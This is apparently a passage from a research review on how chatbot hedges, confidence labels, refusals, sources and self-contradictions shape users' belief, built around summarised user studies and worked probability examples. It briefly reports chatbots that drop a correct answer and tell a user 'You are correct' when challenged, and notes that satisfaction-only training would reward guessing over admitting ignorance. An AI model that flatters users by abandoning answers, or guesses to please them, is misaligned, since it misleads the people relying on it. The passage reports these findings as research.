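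How much a contradiction should lower belief in the main claim depends on how often right and wrong answers contradict themselves. If 5% of a chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones contradict themselves, a user who is 80% sure of an answer should drop to 50% after spotting a contradiction. If the user checks carefully and finds none, belief should rise only to about 83%, because most wrong answers are consistent too.

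All this assumes that the user notices, and smooth prose may make that less likely. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Schwarz describes an experiment in which 88% of people missed the error when the question was in a clear font and 52% missed it when the font was hard to read. Participants had been told that some questions might be faulty. People can also mistake ease of reading for coherence. They judged sets of three words to be more closely related when the print had stronger contrast.

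The Moses question conflicts with what readers know, not with another sentence on the page, so it is only indirectly relevant to self-contradiction. Still, it suggests that fluency and contradiction interact, and that a contradiction should reduce belief less in polished prose. It also gives a reason to doubt that clumsy wording always reduces belief. If difficulty only makes an answer feel less true, people should believe clumsy correct answers less. But if it makes readers think harder, they could believe wrong answers less and correct ones just as much.

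### Displayed uncertainty: confidence persuades until it fails

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Among people this is often reasonable, because they tend to be surer of what they know and may lose face if they bluff. The heuristic predicts that users will believe a chatbot more when it says "definitely" than when it says "probably", and more when it shows a confidence score of 90% than one of 55%, whether or not the answer is right. How much the displayed confidence helps users tell right answers from wrong ones depends on its cue validity, which is how well it predicts whether an answer is right.

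Users who discover an error should lose more trust in a chatbot if it sounded confident. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be careful, and right 95% of the time when it sounds certain, or bluffing, and right only 60% of the time despite always sounding certain. The user should give its next confident answer a 78% chance of being right. That chance rises to 81% after one confident answer turns out to be correct and falls to 64% after one turns out to be wrong. An error that came with a warning would reduce trust less, since careful advisers also make mistakes when they are unsure. An experiment in which nobody learns the right answers can test whether confidence persuades users, but not whether it lowers their trust after an error.

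Admitting doubt could also make a chatbot seem honest. A 55% confidence label would then lower belief in the answer it accompanies and raise belief in the unlabelled answer next to it. An experiment that measured belief only in the labelled answer would miss the increase.

The form of the warning may also matter. In an exploratory analysis by Ye and colleagues, qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" weakened the effect of repetition, while labels marking a statement as false had no reliable effect. The analysis included only seven estimates for qualifiers and five for labels, and both cast more doubt on a claim than an ordinary hedge does.

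Some evidence suggests that people remember a claim for longer than they remember a warning that it is false. Schwarz describes an experiment in which older and younger adults read health claims marked "true" or "false", some of them three times. Immediately afterwards, repeated warnings made people less likely to accept the false claims. Three days later, the older adults were more likely to believe a claim the more often they had read that it was false.

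### Prompt structure: asking for agreement

People tend to ask questions to which "yes" would confirm what they already think, even when they do not want it to be true. Someone who suspects that a new medicine is causing headaches will naturally ask "Can this medicine cause headaches?" rather than "What usually causes headaches?" Because of this form of confirmation bias, users' questions should lean towards their existing beliefs, and users should accept an answer more readily when it agrees with the question. Whether this helps or harms them should depend on whether their assumption is right.

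The direction of a search can affect belief even when people did not choose it. In their first experiment, Tamayo and colleagues randomly assigned participants to argue for or against the headlines. Those who argued for them rated their credibility 4.92 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.65 for those who argued against them. Some participants may have felt their ratings should match the reasons they had just written. Even so, typing "Why is this true?" may shift a user's belief slightly before any answer arrives.

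Typing a claim makes it more familiar, which should make it seem truer, but Mattavelli and colleagues' results suggest that phrasing it as a question weakens this effect. They used yes-or-no questions, though. A "why" question assumes the claim is true, so it may work more like a statement.

Confirmation bias and Bayes' rule can also seem to predict opposite results when belief change is measured in percentage points. Take a user who is 80% sure of a claim and thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike. By Bayes' rule, an answer that agrees should move the user up 14 points, to 94%, and one that disagrees should move them down 30 points, to 50%. Confirmation bias predicts that the user will give the disagreeing answer too little weight, but it could still move them more points than an agreeing answer would. Comparing changes in odds avoids this problem, because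 without bias the agreeing answer would multiply the odds by the same factor that the disagreeing answer divides them by, which is four in this example.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives the predicted effect of each feature on belief in the AI's answer, with the text of the answer otherwise the same.

| Feature | Mechanism | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Result that would count against the mechanism |
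|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother wording | Ease as a sign of truth | More belief | More belief, by a similar amount | Readers find the answer easier to read but believe it no more |
| Faster reply | Speed as competence | More belief | More belief | A blank delay leaves belief unchanged or raises it |
| Slower reply | Delay as deliberation | More belief | More belief | A blank delay leaves belief unchanged or lowers it |
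| Visible work during a wait | Effort heuristic and labour illusion | More belief, if perceived value carries over to belief | The same | Users perceive more effort but believe the answer no more |
| Contradiction | Coherence check | Less belief, if the reader notices | Less belief, if the reader notices | Readers point out the contradiction but believe the answer as much as a consistent one |
| Higher displayed confidence | Confidence heuristic | More belief, but less after users discover a confident error | The same | Confident and hesitant answers persuade equally before users learn of any errors |
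| Leading question | Confirmation bias | More belief if the answer agrees with the question, less if it disagrees | The same | The same answer changes people's odds equally whether or not it agrees with their question |

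## Experiments on displayed uncertainty

The confidence heuristic predicts that people will believe a chatbot less when it hedges. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, using eight yes-or-no medical questions.

### Hedges in the answer itself

The eight answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four were wrong. Three groups saw them presented as answers from a fictional search engine, while a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could look things up online. One of the three AI groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No", and the rest of the text stayed the same. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The hedged answers were chosen at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether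 an answer was right.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the last two rows do not average exactly to the row above them. The 58.4% is how often people without the AI happened to reach the same answer.

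First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9 compared with plain answers, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same directions. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear", although Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters. The hedged groups differed most clearly in how much people wanted to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with plain answers.

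Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate, which is odd because when an AI is right half the time, trusting all its answers a little less should lead people to reject as many right answers as wrong ones. Yet people who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as people who saw plain answers. Their sensitivity, a signal detection measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.24, against 0.76 with plain answers. They must have got the extra information elsewhere, most likely by checking. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. However, the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how often they used outside sources, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

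The two kinds of hedge also seem to affect trust in unhedged answers differently. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% for answers without a hedge and 70.9% for answers with one. In the first-person group, the gap was smaller (79.5% and 73.4%) and not significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the AI, and therefore its other answers, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt only the answer to that question. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. Participants' explanations fit this too. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often cited conflicting information or a hard question.

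The figures that separate right from wrong answers all come from an exploratory analysis. Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment measured agreement with the AI but could not show whether anyone changed their beliefs.

### Plain and emphatic wording

Wu and colleagues measured belief before and after participants read the answers, and they added a third level of confidence. Each of their 304 participants judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion. A language model wrote six versions of each answer, combining two levels of detail with three of confidence. The low-confidence versions contained hedges, the high-confidence versions contained phrases such as "undoubtedly", and the medium-confidence versions used plain wording with neither. Low-detail answers had one source and one fact, while high-detail answers had at least two sources,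 two facts and two statistics.

| | Hedged | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift towards the AI (points) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Responses that moved away from the AI | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Influence that participants reported (0 to 100) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

Plain answers shifted people's views about 5 points further than hedged ones and made more of them change sides. Emphatic answers also shifted views further than hedged ones, but did not reliably make more people change sides. Extra detail added an estimated 3.7 points to the shift and made more people change sides. Detailed, plainly worded answers shifted views most because the effects of detail and confidence added together, with no significant interaction between them.

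This supports only half of the confidence heuristic, because hedging weakened an answer but emphasis did not strengthen it. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may put people off. However, they report only how each wording compared with hedged answers, not a direct test of emphatic against plain answers. Readers may also have taken plain answers as fully confident, in which case "undoubtedly" could not make them seem more so.

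The hedges did harm in this experiment that was hard to see in the medical one. The AI was always right on factual claims, so a hedge that made people move less towards its answer left them further from the truth. Wording also had more effect on people whose initial beliefs were weak, who often have the most reason to ask.

### Refusals

A refusal is the extreme case of displayed uncertainty, and it leaves users with whatever they believed before. The medical experiment gives a rough idea of when refusing would help. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its plain answer were correct 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. On questions it got right, the figures were 88.5% and 77.9%. At those rates, users would do better with no answer whenever the AI's answer had more than a 25% chance of being wrong. But the people without the AI nearly always searched the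 web, so users who gave up after a refusal would gain less.

Users seem to dislike it when a chatbot refuses to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with replies that appeared as if they were being typed. Depending on the group, the AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. In every group, half of the answers it did give were wrong. People rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, yet were more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal. A developer who trained a chatbot on satisfaction ratings alone would therefore reward it for guessing instead of refusing.

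Giving a reason for a refusal, such as "I found conflicting information", helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, giving reasons raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Even with reasons, two refusals slightly lowered average satisfaction over all 18 replies, from 3.38 to 3.21.

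The experiment also tested whether admitting ignorance on some questions makes a chatbot's other answers more believable. People rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. They were right, because the researchers had rotated the refusals across questions, so the remaining answers were no better. A real chatbot that refused when it was unsure would be more accurate on the questions it did answer, and users who noticed this over time might come to trust those answers more.

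### How a model's confidence is produced

The researchers chose where to put the hedges and refusals in these experiments. A real chatbot has to estimate its confidence to place them, and there are three common ways to do that.

The first uses the probabilities with which the model writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these into a score for each word:

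uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets an uncertainty of 29%. But a word can get a high uncertainty just because the same fact can be phrased in several ways. If a model is equally likely to write that the Olympics "took place" or "happened" in Rio, the verb gets a low probability although no fact about the Olympics is in doubt.

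The second way is to prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating. This takes little compute and works for a whole answer or for each step of an argument, but the ratings tend to be too high.

The third method is to ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) score each sentence in an answer as 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it. If 5 of 20 new answers contradict a sentence, its confidence score is 75%. This avoids the problem of wording, but it is slow and expensive, and a mistake that the model repeats every time scores 100%.

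A model can write "probably" as it writes any other word, without using any of these calculations. Liu and Cohan tested whether each hedge still goes with a consistent level of confidence, which they measured from repeated answers. They used 13 models and 11 sets of questions, and calculated the average confidence behind each hedge on one set. For OpenAI's GPT-5, those averages were off by 11 points on new questions from the same set and by 26 points on questions from other sets. A user who learned how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "I think" on one subject could therefore misjudge its confidence badly on another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, of 8 and 12 points, but partly because its confidence hardly varied from one hedge to another.

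Most models ranked their expressions in a fairly similar order from one set to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from .86 to .39. Readers can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

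Those figures concern the model's consistency, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hedges predict errors. They collected people's numerical readings of 115 expressions, such as 50% for "toss-up", and used them to score hedges by two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They measured how often a wrong answer carried more doubt than a right one, where 50% is chance. The hedges did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, and worse in the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

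Models and people use hedging words differently. When a model writes "possible", the word may indicate much higher confidence than when a person uses it. Duan and colleagues therefore gave each expression a value based on how often the model's answers were correct when it used that expression. With these values, the hedges predicted errors about as well as methods that need repeated answers. Hedges can therefore contain useful information, but people reading a chatbot's answer don't have these values and will usually read "possible" as a person would mean it.

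### Scores for whole answers, steps and words

An interface can also show confidence outside the text. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with 192 people, again using eight medical questions, half of which the AI got wrong. One group saw no scores. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. A third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, in a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it. A fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

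| | No scores | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading uncertain words raised people's overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so people didn't get better at telling them apart. This may be because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict and so stay unshaded, and readers take the unshaded text as checked. A low uncertainty score means only that the word was easy for the model to predict. The rise only just reached statistical significance and was one of about ten outcomes the researchers examined, so the finding needs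 to be replicated.

Scores for the steps did not change agreement, but they reduced checking. People shown scores clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, against 55.7% without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, against 34.2%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. They searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while people without scores showed no significant difference. Neither the drop in checking nor its better targeting measurably changed how many questions they got right.

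The results don't establish that finer scores cause more trust or less checking, because the scores differed in more than their fineness. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two came from asking the model. Readers could adjust how many words were highlighted, and the diagram set out the arguments for and against an answer, which might reduce checking even without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, arguing that each level of detail needs its own method and display. The comparison is therefore useful to a designer choosing among the three, but not for identifying which part of a display was responsible.

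The researchers left overconfident scores as they were, to reflect what current models produce, so the experiment does not show what effect accurate scores would have. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty did not match the quality of its answers.

An uncertainty cue may help more if it comes with suggestions for how to respond. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, puts the most important first, and gives reasons for doubt and possible responses. In a test with 18 people, participants checked answers more efficiently and with less perceived effort than with an interface that showed only confidence cues. As with the step diagram, the interfaces differed in several ways at once, so the test supports the interface as a whole, not any single feature.

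### Labels, percentages and bubbles

Earlier experiments on highlighting had mixed results. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which highlighting increased trust and made answers easier to check, and another in which it reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. The paper's own experiment was much larger, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong plant answer, for example, recommended watering every day, which is far too often.

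The screenshot showed one of five indicators or none:

- a short label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons together with wording that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

High and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the indicators were no guide to the truth.

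Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when the confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. An arbitrary label therefore affected people's judgements as much as whether the answer was true, though both effects were small. The label's effect was also about the same size for right and wrong answers, as the confidence heuristic predicts.

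The type of indicator mattered even less. No two types differed significantly in perceived accuracy after Warren and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. People trusted the chatbot slightly more (by about 0.15 standard deviations) when it showed a confidence label or source icons than when it showed a percentage. Source icons with confidence wording got the highest ratings for giving people enough information to judge the answer, but their advantage over the bubble was similarly small.

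The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and trust and overall impression no longer differed between indicators. Understandably, a clue to whether an answer is right is of little use to someone who already knows. Learning whether the answer was right affected trust much more than the indicators had. Trust was 1.9 standard deviations higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

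Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when people learned that the chatbot's answer was wrong, and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. Warren and colleagues report that the fall was steepest when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. But people shown high confidence tended to trust the chatbot more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. The larger drop does not show that they ended up trusting it less than people who saw a wrong answer given with less confidence.

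These small effects may not carry over to ordinary use. People rated one screenshot, could not click on anything and did not have to act on the answer. Someone deciding whether to take a dose of medicine has more reason to look at a confidence label, and someone who uses a chatbot every day can learn whether its labels are reliable.

### Any cue, or an accurate one?

A cue can make people more cautious about every answer simply by appearing, but it directs their doubt to wrong answers only if it appears more often on those than on right ones (cue validity). Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, so their results show how people respond to a hedge on a right answer and on a wrong one. Those responses can be used to estimate what better-placed hedges would have done, if people had responded to them in the same way.

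In the impersonal group, for example, people were correct on 94.8% of the questions where the AI was right and did not hedge, and on 48.0% of those where it was wrong and hedged. If the AI had been right half the time and had hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, they would have averaged about 71%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, also with an AI that is right half the time.

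| Estimated correct final answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 61% | 61% |
| Hedges at random | 69% | 65% |
| Hedges on all wrong answers and no right ones | 72% | 71% |
| Hedges on all right answers and no wrong ones | 66% | 58% |

Most of the gain from first-person hedges comes from having them at all. Perfect placement adds only about 3 points over random placement, and even hedges that are always misplaced do better than none. Accuracy matters more for impersonal hedges, which do harm when badly placed. These rough estimates rest on exploratory figures and probably understate the value of accurate hedges, because participants answered only eight questions and had little chance to learn whether the hedges meant anything. Regular users would have good reason to respond more strongly to a chatbot's hedges if they proved reliable and to ignore them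 if they proved meaningless.

Random hedges act as a general caution, so they would help less with a more accurate chatbot, but hedges that accurately marked its errors would still be useful. Real hedges probably fall between random and perfect placement, since those that Duan and colleagues examined usually predicted errors better than chance but far from perfectly.

Few studies directly compare more and less accurate signals of confidence. Kim and colleagues describe one from 2023, in which a conversational music recommender showed its confidence through wording and colour, and the researchers varied how accurate those signals were. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, though people may still have rejected some good recommendations. A poor song suggestion does little harm and is easy to recognise, so users could learn how accurate the signals were much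 faster than they could with advice about a drug dose.

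## Experiments on contradictory answers

Hedges and confidence scores are in an answer because a model or a designer put them there. A contradiction gets in by accident, and it warns only the readers who notice it. The two statements can clash in several places:

| Where the clash is | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | "Yes, more than two thirds", followed by population figures that make it half | Experiments with 308 and 604 people |
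| Between repeated answers to one question | "Yes" the first time and "no" the second | Experiments with 252 and 19 people |
| Between turns of a conversation | "Yes", then "I apologise, it is less than two thirds" after the user objects | Chat logs |
| Between AI advisers | One chatbot answers "yes" and another "no" | Indirect only |

Two answers can also differ without contradicting each other. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to 20 questions. Some pairs gave different main answers, while others differed in supporting details or only in wording. Differences in wording were the most common.

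### Explanations and sources

The experiment with the Brazil question was mainly about explanations and sources. Kim and colleagues introduced 308 American adults to a fictional AI system called Theta and warned them that its answers might be inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent. In a two-by-two-by-two design, the answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. Theta was therefore right half the time, but participants did not know that and never learned which answers were wrong.

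The questions came from a set of 12 about odd facts, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions based on two National Geographic Kids books and kept the 12 hardest. The search engine Perplexity supplied the sources, which were real and mostly accurate. The researchers asked participants not to search the web.

The other measures help to explain why sources lowered agreement with wrong answers while explanations raised it.

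| | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of justification, AI right (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rated quality of justification, AI wrong (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question, AI right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question, AI wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Minutes spent, AI right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
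| Minutes spent, AI wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

When answers had explanations but no sources, participants thought the wrong ones were as well justified as the right ones. The explanations also left most of them with no further questions. When answers had sources but no explanations, participants rated wrong answers lower than right ones, spent longer on them and more often had a question. In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when its answer contradicted its sources.

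When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people clicked more.

Whether an interface should show sources alone or sources with an explanation depends on how accurate the AI is. People were correct more often with sources alone when Theta was wrong (31.8% against 23.1%) and with both when Theta was right (79.9% against 73.4%). At those rates, showing both would lead to more correct answers overall if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

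### Three answers that contradicted themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. To see the contradiction in the one about Brazil, a reader has to work out that two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, not 213 million. The text also calls Brazil's share "a significant majority", which makes the contradiction easy to miss.

Readers can spot the contradictions in the other two without arithmetic. One says that skin contains more water than lungs, then gives the water content as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The other says that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then says that echidnas also lay eggs.

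Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. In their comments, 19 people said they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself, including one who wanted to tell it that "213 isn't two thirds of 430".

Even so, participants agreed with self-contradictory wrong answers in seven out of ten responses. Agreement averaged 73.2% for wrong answers without an explanation, with or without sources. The contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation but done little more. People also rated contradictory explanations only slightly lower as justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59 for explanations without a contradiction.

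The 13.6-point gap is weaker evidence than its p-value of .002 suggests, because the 155 responses to contradictory explanations cover only three questions. Kim and colleagues' main analysis accounted for some questions being harder than others, but this one compared raw averages. If agreement had been 83.3% for two of the three contradictory answers, agreement of about 43% with the third would have produced the whole gap. Agreement could have been that low on the echidna question, since many people may already have known that echidnas lay eggs.

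The contradictions also revealed the right answers, so people may have used them to work out the truth without thinking less of Theta. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers people would have rejected because of one.

### Contradictions placed at random

A follow-up experiment fills most of these gaps. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, gave Kim and colleagues' 12 questions to 604 people who used chatbots at most twice a week. For each question they had four answers, all with an explanation and without sources. The Brazil question shows how the four differ:

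| | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No. Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or about 48%. | No. But more than two thirds of the population actually lives in Brazil. |
| Wrong answer | Yes. Brazil has over 210 million people, and its neighbours have far fewer. | Yes. Brazil has over 213 million of the continent's 430 million people. |

Each person answered eight questions and saw each kind of answer twice, with the kinds assigned to questions at random. The analysis also accounted for differences between questions.

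| | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Correct final answers | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Rated quality of justification (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.20 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 22.0% | 43.4% |
| Seconds spent | 57 | 77 |

Contradictions lowered agreement by 23 points, which is strong evidence that people notice them in short texts and react. But people did not get more questions right. Half of Theta's answers were right, so contradictions must have turned people against right answers about as often as wrong ones. People spent 20 seconds longer on a contradictory answer and had more questions about it, but they had no sources to check it against.

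Contradictions did not help people here because they were equally common in right and wrong answers. If they had appeared in all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have risen by about 11 points. Real contradictions probably fall between these two cases. In Kim and colleagues' materials, they occurred in a quarter of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, though 12 answers of each kind are too few to give a reliable rate. At that rate, if a chatbot were right 80% of the time, contradictions would raise users' accuracy by only about one point, because few answers would contain a contradiction.

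The 23-point drop may also be larger than an ordinary contradiction would cause. Chen and colleagues had to press the model to contradict itself, and for some questions told it to begin the contradicting sentence with "However it might be". Some of the resulting texts therefore hedge as well as contradict themselves. For example, the right answer about gorillas says they don't have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans, then says they might have more than twice as much hair. In the medical experiment on hedges, people agreed with impersonally hedged answers about 14 points less often than with unhedged ones from the same AI. Hedging could therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, since other texts contradict themselves without hedging.

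What people have heard about AI may affect how they treat contradictions. Before the questions, three quarters of Chen and colleagues' participants watched one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the machine video, which explains that a model writes by predicting the next word, agreed with 57.1% of contradictory answers, compared with 62.3% across all groups. They accepted consistent answers as readily as everyone else. The video seems to have made them more alert to contradictions but not warier in general. That would improve their judgement only where contradictions are a sign of error.

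### Several answers at once

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, but someone who asks only once won't see this. An interface can reveal it by showing several answers together. Lee and colleagues tested this idea with 252 people, using passages that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 with the older GPT-3.5 model. Participants first said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three passages, each naming either the United Kingdom (the right answer) or Germany.

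When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people (95%) whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to it. When two passages named one country and the third named the other, 38 of 54 people (70%) switched to the majority answer. The share was almost the same whether the majority was right (71%) or wrong (69%). As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, contradictions made people harder to persuade without making them better at telling which answer was right.

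People who saw conflicting passages also thought the AI less capable. Their average comprehension scores were similar to those of people who saw no conflict. Lee and colleagues report that conflict improved comprehension, which would be a reason to show it on purpose, but the benefit appears only after statistical adjustment for factors such as how many passages were right and which came first. Even then, it appears with two passages but not with three. One of the three comprehension questions asked for the main answer, so the score partly measured which passage people believed. The experiment also used a single question about a single fact, so its results could depend even more on the particular material than those of Kim and colleagues, who used three contradictory answers.

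Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed people ten answers at once. Stochasticity is the element of chance in how a model picks its words. They recruited 19 people at a university, most of them doctoral students, and gave each one a single question. Each participant saw the response in three forms: one answer, ten plain answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. Ratings of trust, workload and how human the AI seemed did not differ significantly between the three. With so few people, the study could have missed even fairly large effects, so the participants' comments are more useful than their ratings.

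Some people treated agreement among the answers as confirmation. One person asked who invented the light bulb and found that the answers overlapped a lot, "which makes me feel like it's pretty reliable". Another said disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the variety of facts across the answers as a sign that the system was "really knowledgeable". So people may see differences between answers as breadth instead of contradiction, at least when the main point stays the same.

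Checking answers against each other works badly when the model keeps making the same mistake. One of Swoopes and colleagues' questions was a logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten plain answers began by naming Keira, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

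The reasoning in those answers was a better guide than the vote. Five of the eight later included the claim that Keira's brother must be younger than her, which rules her out. Several participants pointed out differences between the answers to this puzzle, but a user who saw only one of those five answers would have had to find the contradiction within it.

### Reversals and rival advisers

A chatbot can also change its answer partway through a conversation. Even if it openly corrects itself, the user has to decide whether the new answer is better than the old one. There is much less evidence on how people decide this than on contradictions within one answer.

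*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examines students' conversations with ChatGPT, including replies in which it apologises and changes its answer. In one, it says it made a calculation error and starts again. In another, it tells the student "You are correct" and adopts the student's answers. Students often noticed wrong or contradictory replies, and responded with frustration or by trying to get the conversation back on track. Chat logs like these can't show which answer a student ended up believing, or what the student would have believed if ChatGPT had kept its first answer.

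How much a reversal should change a user's mind depends on what prompted it. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and, when a user asks "Are you sure?", reverses 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A reversal is then evidence of error, because the chatbot is three times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. But it has four times as many right answers to reverse, so out of 100 answers it would reverse 16 right ones and 12 wrong ones. The original answer would still be right 57% of the time after a reversal, compared with 89% of the time when the chatbot kept its answer. A user who always accepted the latest answer would be right 76% of the time, while one who always kept the first would be right 80% of the time.

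Disagreement between separate AI advisers also raises the question of how far their errors overlap. If two chatbots are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages, an answer they agree on is still right only 80% of the time. The logic puzzle suggests that ten answers from one model are closer to the second case.

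None of the four experiments described here showed participants a chatbot changing its answer or two AI systems disagreeing. The closest evidence on disagreeing advisers comes from Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which some participants read two conflicting passages. If two opposite answers come from equally reliable sources, they should cancel out and leave the reader's belief unchanged. Yet one participant noted that one of the answers matched their earlier guess, and took this as a sign that the guess might be correct. People who reason like this could become surer of what they already thought each time two chatbots disagree.

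## Experiments on fluency: wording and pace

Researchers can vary an answer's fluency through its wording or its pace. Most such experiments on AI text measure how good or credible the text seems to people. Few test whether people believe a particular answer, and none described here measures belief both before and after people see the answer.

### Is AI prose easy to read?

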